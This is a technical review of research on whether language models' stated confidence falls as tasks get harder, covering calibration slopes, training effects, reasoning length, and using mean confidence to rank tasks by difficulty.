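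Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) made this comparison more systematically in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They tested six reasoning models against ordinary versions built on the same underlying models, using six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Better calibration doesn't by itself mean a steeper slope, but their results on two trivia sets allow a rough check of the slope, since NonambigQA was harder than TriviaQA for every model. The table gives confidence slopes between the two sets, with mean confidence estimated as accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE). In the main test, models chose one of ten labeled probability ranges. In an additional test, they gave a plain number, as in LifeEval.

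| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Slopes, labeled ranges | Slopes, plain number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.16 and 0.35 | 0.09 and 0.20 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.07 and 0.29 | 0.28 and 0.13 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 0.16 and 0.22 | 0.07 and 0.23 |
| Qwen3 with thinking off and on | not usable | 0.29 and 0.06 |

(The published results for Qwen3 with thinking on and labeled ranges are identical to those of another model, QwQ, which is probably a copying error.)

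The reasoning model has the steeper slope in all three usable pairs with labeled ranges, but in only two of four with plain numbers. These estimates are uncertain because accuracy plus ECE may overstate mean confidence on the easier set. In the worst case, R1-Distill-Qwen's slope with labeled ranges would be zero instead of 0.35. Even if the estimates are right, these reasoning models' slopes are at most 0.35, far below the 0.8 or more that LifeEval implies for four of its five reasoning models.

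Yoon and colleagues also used a second model to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, cutting the passages that considered alternatives or backtracked. R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, but the upper bound on its mean confidence rose from 77 to 89 percent on TriviaQA and from 69 to 84 percent on NonambigQA. Considering other answers therefore seems to lower confidence, and the effect was slightly larger on NonambigQA, the harder set.

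More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they forced models that had finished reasoning to continue. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that GPT-5's numerical confidence was better calibrated with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) than with none, but *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that larger reasoning budgets cause overconfidence.

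### A difficulty cue in the prompt

LifeEval makes difficulty unusually easy to detect, because the margin is a number in the prompt. A model could follow a simple rule and state 10, 35, 60 and 85 percent for the four margins. For the 25-year-old man above, this rule would match the best achievable probabilities almost exactly, even though the model never judges whether a particular guess is good. Benchmark questions contain no such number, which may be one reason the models' difficulty ratings in *Wrong and More Confident* were so uninformative.

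The models' other results suggest that a good confidence slope on LifeEval doesn't predict a good one on ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7's slope was about 0.82 on LifeEval but only 0.15 across the four ordinary question sets in the same study. Haiku 3's slope was 0.00 on LifeEval but 0.19 on the ordinary sets, slightly steeper than Sonnet 3.7's.

Because the prompt states the margin, the poor results are more informative than the good ones. A model may stay confident on a hard benchmark question because it failed to detect the difficulty. That explanation is much weaker for Haiku 3 and the two Llama models, whose confidence hardly changed when the prompt asked for a guess within 1 year instead of 20. Their problem must lie at least partly in how they turn an obvious cue into a confidence score.

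LifeEval also involves a different kind of uncertainty from a benchmark, where each question has a right answer that the model may or may not know. Even a perfect statistician could not know a given person's age at death, so the task is to work out how widely ages at death vary, and the prompt tells the model to reason from what it knows about population statistics. A model that does this calculation well will have a low coefficient, but this isn't evidence that it can judge the limits of its own knowledge.

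### Life tables in the training data

Some models may have remembered the Social Security tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the written reasoning in all 8,261 responses for specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in 22 percent of responses and weak evidence in another 27 percent. The share with strong evidence was about 71 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 percent for GPT-o3, 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 10 percent for every other model. The four models with the highest shares are also the four that probably reasoned at length, so LifeEval can't separate the benefit of long reasoning from the benefit of recalling the tables.

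Michael and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only responses without any such evidence. The hard-easy effect remained, and the coefficient hardly changed for several models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0.177 on 692 questions) and Haiku 3 (0.990 on 731). Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient fell from 0.327 to 0.264. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 had only 35 to 45 questions left, too few to tell whether their low coefficients depend on memory. GPT-o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412 on its 36 remaining questions.

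This check is imperfect because a model can use a remembered figure without writing it down, especially when its explanation is short. The remaining questions are also not a random sample. They were easier, as Llama-3.1-70B averaged 66 percent on them and 54 percent on the full set. Still, the Claude Sonnet results are fairly good evidence that a model's confidence can follow the margin closely without exact recall of the tables.

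### Related tests, including newer models

The models in LifeEval date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The closest tests reverse the task by fixing the confidence level and having the model choose the margin. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models to answer rough-estimation questions with ranges that should contain the true answer 99 percent of the time. On average, the ranges contained it only 65 percent of the time.

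*QuantSightBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro forecasting questions and varied the confidence level stated in the prompt. All three models gave ranges that were too narrow at 80, 90 and 95 percent, and the shortfall grew at higher levels. The models widened their ranges too little as the requested confidence rose. This resembles the weak response to the margin in LifeEval, but the tasks differ too much to compare effect sizes. More reasoning effort generally improved the ranges, but it made little difference for GPT-5.1.

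## Experiments on what produces the stated number

Some models state nearly the same confidence on easy and hard LifeEval tasks, which suggests a problem in how they arrive at the number. Researchers have studied how models do this by supplying answers instead of having the model produce them, rewording the prompt, examining the model's internals and changing its training. Most of these studies measure calibration error, which can improve without confidence becoming more sensitive to difficulty.

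### Lower confidence and steeper confidence

Let $c_R$ be a model's average confidence on its right answers and $c_W$ its average confidence on its wrong ones. In a task with accuracy $a$,

$$\bar c = a\,c_R + (1-a)\,c_W$$

If $c_R$ and $c_W$ are the same in every task, the confidence slope is simply $c_R - c_W$. (A model that is also less sure of its right answers on harder tasks has a steeper slope than this.)

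Suppose a model gets 90 percent right on one task and 30 percent on another, and averages 95 percent confidence on its right answers and 85 percent on its wrong ones. The table compares two ways of changing its confidence.

| | Mean confidence, easy task (%) | Mean confidence, hard task (%) | Overconfidence, hard task (points) | Confidence slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 88 | 58 | 0.1 |
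| All confidence 20 points lower | 74 | 68 | 38 | 0.1 |
| Confidence in wrong answers 40 points lower | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |

Only the change in the third row makes confidence respond more to difficulty. In the second row, stated confidence still differs by only six points between the two tasks, and the model is now underconfident by 16 points on the easy one. Testing only the hard task would miss this and show a large improvement, with ECE falling from 58 to 38 points if every confidence group on that task stays overconfident.

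### Plausible answers

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the question fixed and varied the answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia, science questions, questions about common misconceptions, and four MMLU subjects. In place of the model's own guess, they inserted either the dataset's reference answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The model only had to add the probability that that answer was correct.

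On average, the models gave the correct answers only 5.6 points more confidence than the plausible wrong ones. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46 percent of pairs, and gave the wrong answer more in 22 percent. They did state low confidence, 18 percent on average, when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to a different question. But Kim and Kang did this only for questions that no other model had answered wrongly, which were probably easy ones where a bad answer stands out.

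In one comparison, the wording of an answer affected stated confidence more than whether the answer was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and models gave the main form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. The main form also matched the wording of the models' own correct answers 77 percent of the time, against 18 percent for the alternative. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

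By the formula above, a gap of 5.6 points gives a slope of about 0.06. That estimate leaves out any effect of the question, because the question is the same within each pair. When the models rated their own answers in the ordinary way, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.70, which is better than the swapped answers would suggest. The models therefore probably state lower confidence on some questions whatever the answer, and get those questions wrong more often. A slope across tasks depends on this sensitivity to the question.

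*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a circuit, a small set of internal components that work together. Within each model, the circuit was largely the same across datasets, and it responded to the model's chosen answer mostly regardless of whether that answer was correct. Adjusting only its ten most important components improved calibration considerably. If the circuit adds a similar amount to stated confidence on every dataset, that would explain why confidence is high, but weakening the circuit would mainly lower confidence on all tasks. Confidence would fall more steeply with difficulty only if the circuit adds more to wrong answers than to right ones, or if it had pushed so many numbers up to 100 that differences between tasks disappeared.

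### Willingness to stand behind an answer

Stated confidence may reflect whether a model will commit to its answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a second stage would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose either to pass it on to a user or to reply "I don't know."

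The study covered eight models. Four, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered without extended reasoning on MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B, also answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam and from SuperGPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

Kumaran compared how well stated confidence predicted the later decision with how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers showed no such difference. In the four models without extended reasoning, these probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51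 to 0.68.

A gap of this kind could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model declined whenever its confidence fell below some cutoff, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly but correctness only roughly. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities could predict. For confidence stated in words, the remainder still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This is good evidence of a separate component, as long as the internal probabilities capture most of the information a model has about its answer. That is less certain for the reasoning models, because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than the internal probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two.

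Gemma 4's internal state provides similar evidence. A simple classifier applied to this state just after the answer, before any mention of the decision, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

If confidence follows willingness to commit, its slope depends on how much that willingness falls on harder tasks. The reasoning models declined to commit more often after wrong answers than after right ones in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, but only by 5 to 26 percentage points. Replacing confidence in the formula with the share of answers a model stands behind gives slopes of 0.05 to 0.26, close to the 0.07 to 0.35 found for stated confidence between school arithmetic and Humanity's Last Exam. The match could be a coincidence, since the formula assumes that the rates of declining after right and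 wrong answers stay the same across tasks, but it is what one would expect if the same internal state drives both confidence and willingness to commit.

### Few values and unstable formats

Some newer models use even fewer confidence values than the multiples of 5 that Xiong and colleagues found in 2023. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, and that more than half of its answers were given a confidence of exactly 95. They found the same pattern on four datasets and with a second model.

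A model that states only a few confidence values can still have a much lower average on harder tasks, as long as it uses the lower values more often when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model states only 95 or 60. If it states 60 on 10 percent of the questions in an easy task and 80 percent in a hard one, its average confidence falls from 91.5 to 67. Gemma 4 didn't switch to lower values in this way in Kumaran's study. More than 98 percent of its numerical confidence ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, although none of the four models tested without extended reasoning got even half of those questions right.

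Merdjanovska and colleagues propose weighting each digit the model could have written by its probability, which gives finer values without extra computation. This improved the ranking of answers within datasets, but better ranking does not by itself lower the average confidence on a hard dataset.

The format of the request is a bigger obstacle to comparing tasks. Ghosh and colleagues found that small Qwen2.5 models gave barely related answers when asked for their confidence in different formats. They used 500 questions from each of six sets: popular facts from PopQA, obscure facts from PopQA, SimpleQA, arithmetic problems from GSM8K, easy MATH problems, and hard MATH problems. Before the experiment, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating two formats as equivalent. The most strongly correlated pair, five-level labels and a choice to answer or pass, reached only 0.25.

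They also recalibrated confidence separately for each combination of model and question set, using answers they had already graded. This raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and a confidence signal read from inside the models from 0.09 to 0.83. The increase came mostly because the recalibrated scores reflected differences in difficulty between combinations, which they took from the graded answers. A study that reports only recalibrated confidence can therefore show a steep slope that is absent from the confidence the models stated.

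Confidence ratings in different formats agree much more closely in some reasoning models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a 0–9 scale, a 1–100 scale and the labels low, medium and high on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. For each format, it ranks the markers that introduce a proposed answer in a model's reasoning by the confidence stated for them. In each of three models, the rankings correlated at 0.93 or higher on average across formats. Most of the numbers from the small Qwen2.5 models were 90 or higher, so the format may matter most when stated confidence hardly varies.

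Stated confidence can shift even between prompts with the same meaning. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used equivalent prompts to ask two models how confident they were in fixed answers to 100 trivia questions, and confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. Some of these changes may cancel out when averaged. Confidence still separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, but those figures are based on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other.

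Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also affect stated confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, put praise, criticism or an unrelated sentence, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy," before the question. All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the models' internal probabilities. Telling the models to report those probabilities didn't significantly help.

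### Training on human preferences

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) was among the early studies to link this training to overconfidence. Models trained on human feedback used more phrases expressing certainty than phrases expressing doubt, while the models without this training did the opposite. The human raters marked down expressions of doubt but didn't favor expressions of certainty.

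Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias for numbers. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. Training with such a reward raises stated confidence on all questions and does not reward lowering it on hard ones.

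Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other, PPO-C, adjusts the reward during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of these rewards, and $s$ is stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence increases the reward for an above-average answer and reduces it for a below-average one.

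They tested both on six datasets. The table shows upper bounds on mean confidence, again calculated as accuracy plus ECE, for Llama3-8B answering without step-by-step reasoning. The model answered 10 to 12 percent of GSM8K questions correctly and 87 to 91 percent of the science questions in SciQ.

| Training | Average over six datasets (≤ %) | GSM8K (≤ %) | SciQ (≤ %) | Approximate slope over six datasets |
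|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 94 | 98 | 97 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary preference training | 95 | 99 | 98 | −0.02 |
| PPO-M | 92 | 96 | 92 | −0.05 |
| PPO-C | 87 | 91 | 94 | 0.01 |

PPO-C lowered average confidence by about eight points compared with ordinary preference training, but the slope stayed near zero. The same calculation for Mistral-7B gives slopes between −0.01 and 0.01 in all four versions. Both remedies reduced calibration error, but neither made confidence fall on harder datasets.

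The first row also suggests that preference training explains little of the overconfidence. Before that stage, Llama3-8B already stated close to 98 percent confidence on arithmetic problems it almost always got wrong. Preference training seems to have added only about one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues compared 30 models and found that the instruction-tuned versions stated higher confidence than the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.287 for the tuned versions and 0.191 for the base versions. But the prompts for the base models contained worked examples with confidence scores of 4 to 6 out of 10, so these models may partly have copied moderate numbers. Across combinations of task, model and prompt, the correlation between mean stated confidence and mean internal probability was −0.005 for the tuned models and 0.26 for the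 base models.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on one model, Qwen3-4B, using the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and preference training made calibration worse. On arithmetic and trivia, the rejected answer in each preference pair was an empty string, so training never compared a right answer with a plausible wrong one. Ordinary preference data might have a different effect.

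### Training for better confidence

Developers can also train confidence directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. As in answer-free confidence estimation, the models made the prediction before answering. In tests on topics absent from their training data, the correlation between stated confidence and the probability that the model gave to the correct option rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

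The comparison is imperfect because the models stated a number before training, but afterwards Yax and colleagues read the prediction from the models' internal activity. Training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions, so the original versions had to answer them. The results show more about what a model can learn about its own accuracy than about what it will say in a chat.

The models learned to predict accuracy itself only on questions close to their training data, such as new types of arithmetic problem that resembled the old ones. On more distant questions, their predictions followed the consistency of their answers, which Yax and colleagues define as

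$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was much too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer.

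Ranking tasks by consistency can put them in the wrong order of difficulty. Suppose on one four-option task a model gives 97 percent probability to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of the others. Its accuracy is 1 percent and its consistency is 0.88. On another task it guesses evenly, so its accuracy is 25 percent and its consistency is 0. Confidence that follows consistency would be far higher on the first task, even though the model does worse on it. Training of this kind should therefore produce a good slope when models fail by guessing, and a poor one when they fail because of shared misconceptions.

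*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) reports another limit on transfer. Training a model's stated confidence on some reasoning tasks improved it on other reasoning tasks, and training on retrieval tasks, which require finding or copying information, helped with other retrieval tasks. But training on one family made calibration and accuracy worse on the other. Transfer recovered when uncertainty about reasoning and uncertainty about the location of the evidence were treated as separate quantities. Without such a correction, a difference in mean confidence between a reasoning task and a retrieval task could reflect which of them resembles the training data.

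Training can also fail because of the examples chosen. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. As preregistered, Cacioli trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was correct. After training, AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy by almost eight points. Nearly all the remaining questions had a target of 95 percent, so the training data included almost no examples of lower confidence.

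In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the other questions back. AUROC rose to 0.77, and the model almost always stated either 5 or 95 percent confidence. Answers given 95 percent confidence were right 77 percent of the time, and those given 5 percent were right 22 percent of the time. From these figures, average confidence was about 75 percent on right answers and 26 percent on wrong ones. The formula then gives a slope of about 0.5, much steeper than in most of the benchmark comparisons, even though the model used almost only two values.

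This result may not carry over to other kinds of questions. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC was only 0.62. If the model used the same two values there, the slope would be about 0.2. Accuracy on the trivia questions also fell from 57 to 50 percent, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence.

Other recent methods leave open whether stated confidence falls as tasks get harder. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a stage of fine-tuning on confidence before reinforcement learning. With stated confidence averaged over repeated answers, ECE fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on data similar to the training set and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other data. Lower stated confidence overall could produce improvements like these, even if the way it varies with difficulty did not change. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*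 (2026) found that stated numbers on programming problems stayed on a few values that right and wrong answers shared, even after training aimed specifically at calibration. It proposes reading confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead.

### Longer reasoning

On LifeEval, the reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty much better than the chat models' did, but more reasoning can also make a model overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* gives a theoretical argument for this. Suppose a model settles on an answer at the start and its later reasoning mostly supports that answer. If its confidence depends on how consistent the reasoning looks, each supporting step raises its confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. If models also reason for longer on hard problems, confidence would rise most on those problems, and so would fall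 less as tasks get harder. The argument fails when a model reconsiders its answer, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing the passages where a model did so raised its confidence.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested the effect of longer reasoning by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly large reasoning budgets. The model read statements from climate reports and judged whether experts had low, medium, high or very high confidence in them. Longer reasoning raised its ratings, and beyond a modest budget its accuracy stopped improving and then fell. Across the models tested, overestimates were concentrated on statements in which experts had low or medium confidence. However, the models were rating experts' confidence, and a model could overrate that while judging its own answers well.

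Models are often less confident on questions they reason about for longer. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, reasoning raised confidence on average, but the longest chains of reasoning had the lowest confidence. Both can be true because models write more on questions they find hard. The proposed explanation for the increase is that reasoning gradually converges on a conclusion, which makes the final answer very probable by the time the model writes it. Some of the study's measures use these answer probabilities, so the explanation may apply less well to confidence the model states as a number.

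*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tests models on tasks with several valid solutions, where the model has to find as many as it can. As the tasks became more complex, models using short reasoning found a much smaller share of the solutions but stayed highly confident. With long reasoning, confidence fell. Changing the temperature had little effect on calibration, so the better calibration with long reasoning probably comes from the extra reasoning and not from more varied answers.

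## Using mean confidence to rank tasks without labels

On most benchmarks, a model's mean confidence falls by only a point or two for every ten points of accuracy it loses. Whether this is enough to rank tasks by difficulty depends on how much other things, such as the subject or style of the questions, affect mean confidence.

### When a small slope is enough

Suppose a model's mean confidence on a task with true accuracy $a$ is

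$$\bar c = k + b\,a + t + e$$

Here $k$ sets the overall level of confidence and $b$ is the confidence slope. The term $t$ is a task-specific bias, the amount by which a task raises or lowers confidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Its standard deviation across tasks is $u$. The term $e$ is sampling error. If a task has $n$ questions and stated confidence has standard deviation $s$ across them, the standard deviation of $e$ is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

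Now take two tasks whose accuracies differ by $D$ points. The constant $k$ cancels, so their mean confidences should differ by $bD$. Each task adds its own bias and sampling error, which gives the difference a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(u^2+s^2/n)}$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the easier task has the higher mean confidence with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{bD}{\sqrt{2\,(u^2+s^2/n)}}\right)$$

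where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $D = 20$, $b = 0.15$, $u = 5$, $s = 8$ and $n = 200$, the numerator is 3 and the denominator is $\sqrt{2 \times 25.32}$, or 7.1. The ratio is 0.42, and the probability is 66 percent. The table gives more cases with the same $s$ and $n$.

| Slope $b$ | Task bias $u$ (points) | Correct order, $D$ = 10 (%) | $D$ = 20 (%) | $D$ = 40 (%) |
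|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 | 58 | 66 | 80 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 82 | 97 | over 99 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 88 | 99 | over 99 |

A slope of 0.15 is typical of the benchmark comparisons, and 0.85 is close to what Moore and Healy found for people estimating their quiz scores. The small slope with little task bias ranks tasks almost as well as the large slope with a lot of task bias. Once sampling error is negligible, ranking accuracy depends only on the ratio of $u$ to $b$.

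Adding questions reduces sampling error but leaves task bias unchanged. With a slope of 0.15 and a bias of 5 points, the probability of correctly ranking two tasks 20 points apart is 65 percent with 20 questions per task and 66 percent with any larger number. With a bias of 1 point, it rises from 85 percent with 20 questions to 97 percent with 200, and can't exceed 98 percent. Sampling error equals the bias when $n = (s/u)^2$, which is about 3 questions for a bias of 5 points and 64 for a bias of 1.

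The assumed $s$ of 8 points is plausible for a model that uses only a few high values. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 5.2 points for DeepSeek V4, the smallest among the six models tested. A larger $s$ matters only when bias is small. If $s$ were 20, the 97 percent in the table would fall to 89, but the 66 percent would hardly change.

The size of the bias depends on how similar the tasks are. Michael and colleagues found that mean confidence was nine points lower on reading questions than on science questions, although accuracy was almost the same. A typical difference between two tasks' biases is $\sqrt{2}\,u$, so a nine-point difference suggests a $u$ of about 6. One pair of tasks gives only a rough estimate, but it shows that assuming a bias of 5 points isn't pessimistic for benchmarks from different sources.

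The formula also assumes that bias is unrelated to accuracy. If a benchmark's creators selected questions that earlier models got wrong, the bias probably pushes the ranking away from the correct order, so the ranking will be wrong more often than the formula predicts.

A ranking should also use the same model for every task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the six models' mean confidence ranged from 62 to 88 percent on the same material, so comparing one model's confidence on tax law with another's on chemistry would mostly reflect the choice of model.

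### What a few checked answers are worth

The alternative to ranking by confidence is to pay someone to check some answers. Suppose the model gets 70 percent right on one task and 50 percent on another. If an expert checks two answers from each task, and a coin toss settles ties, this ranks the tasks correctly 65 percent of the time. With a slope of 0.15 and a task bias of 5 points, ranking by 200 confidence figures per task is therefore about as accurate as checking two answers per task. With a bias of 1 point, it is about as accurate as checking 40.

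Checked answers are even more valuable when the goal is to estimate accuracy itself. The obvious way to get an estimate from mean confidence is to reverse the equation:

$$\hat a = \frac{\bar c - k}{b}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{u^2+s^2/n}}{b}$$

Dividing by $b$ multiplies every error by $1/b$, which is 6.7 for a slope of 0.15 and 1.2 for a slope of 0.85. The standard errors for the three cases in the table are 34, 8 and 6 points. An estimate of 60 percent accuracy with a standard error of 34 points is too imprecise to be useful.

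This magnification also applies to errors that don't affect a ranking. If a new prompt wording lowers mean confidence by 4 points on every task, a shift no larger than Meyer and colleagues found between equivalent prompts, the ranking stays the same. But with a slope of 0.15, every accuracy estimate falls by 27 points. An error in the slope has a similar effect. A task with mean confidence 6 points below that of a known task ranks as harder whether the slope is 0.15 or 0.10, but its estimated accuracy is 40 points lower than the known task's in the first case and 60 points lower in the second.

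In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) measured how well a few labeled examples predict a model's accuracy on the rest of a task. They drew random samples from seven multiple-choice tasks and repeated this 100 times for each of three small Qwen models.

| Labeled examples per task | Average error in estimated accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 to 40 |
| 4 | 14 to 18 |
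| 16 | 7 to 9 |
| 64 | 4 to 5 |

Sixteen checked answers per task therefore work nearly as well as 200 confidence figures in the favorable case, where a 1-point bias gives the confidence figures an average error of about 6 points. They work far better when the bias is 5 points, which raises that error to about 27 points.

### Ranking nine science sets

Mean confidence can rank tasks well even when it varies much less than accuracy, as the plain-prompt results of Xu and colleagues show. Across their nine science sets, Llama-3-70B's accuracy varies by 59 points, while its mean confidence, calculated here as accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), varies by only about 11. Yet ranking the sets by mean confidence gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.96.

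The confidence and accuracy rankings differ in two places, apart from a tie in accuracy between high-school and college biology. Llama was slightly more confident on high-school physics than on high-school chemistry, although it got 60 percent right in physics and 67 percent in chemistry. It was also more confident on college physics than on expert biology, although its accuracy was about one point higher on expert biology. With 100 questions, measured accuracy has a standard error of about five points, so either mismatch could be due to an error in the accuracy ranking rather than the confidence ranking.

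The ranking works because the nine means lie very close to a straight line. The line has a slope of 0.18, and the scatter around it has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, including sampling error. The formula gives a probability of more than 99 percent that two sets 20 points apart in accuracy will be ranked correctly, and 76 percent for two sets 5 points apart. If task bias had been 5 points, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy would have been about 0.6, with the same slope.

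The same calculation gives rank correlations of 0.97 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.88 for GPT-4o, but these are less reliable. The recovered means are upper bounds calculated partly from accuracy, so errors in them tend to make the two rankings agree. If the true means for the two easy biology sets were as low as they could be, the rank correlations would be 0.92 for Llama, 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Claude.

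Nine sets are also very few, and task bias is probably small among them because they cover similar subjects and share a format and a prompt. Someone comparing tax law with chemistry, or multiple-choice questions with open ones, can't assume a scatter of one point.

### More varied tasks

*Beyond Confidence* covers a much more varied collection of 12 models and 38 tasks, including programming, chess, proverb translation, physics and moral reasoning. After each task, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence and the effort the task had required. These ratings can rank tasks even though they are not probabilities. The table gives the rank correlation, across tasks, between a model's average rating and its accuracy. The signs are reversed for effort, so a positive value means that the model reported more effort on tasks where it did worse.

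| Model | Confidence, standard tasks | Confidence, hard tasks | Effort, standard tasks | Effort, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
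| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The median rank correlation between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.50 on the standard tasks and 0.66 on the hard ones. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed across tasks, a rank correlation of 0.5 means that ranking by mean confidence puts about two out of three pairs of tasks in the right order. This is close to the 66 percent in the formula's example with a slope of 0.15 and a bias of 5 points. GPT-5.2 mini's correlation of 0.88 on the hard tasks corresponds to about 85 percent of pairs.

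The correlations for single models are uncertain, especially on the hard tasks, where there are far fewer tasks and only correlations of about 0.6 or more are statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation fell from 0.55 on the standard tasks to 0.25 on the hard ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.24 to 0.78. A good ranking on one collection of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a good one on another, even with the same model and prompt.

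Effort ranked the tasks better than confidence for nine of the 12 models on the standard tasks and for eight on the hard tasks, with one tie. This may be because effort ratings have more room to vary. The models gave the maximum confidence rating 37 percent of the time but the minimum effort rating only 6 percent. Different models also ranked the tasks much more similarly by effort than by confidence, so effort may reflect how demanding a task looks in general. If so, effort ratings might not show that a model is unusually weak at one kind of task. But larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings also depend on the model's ability.

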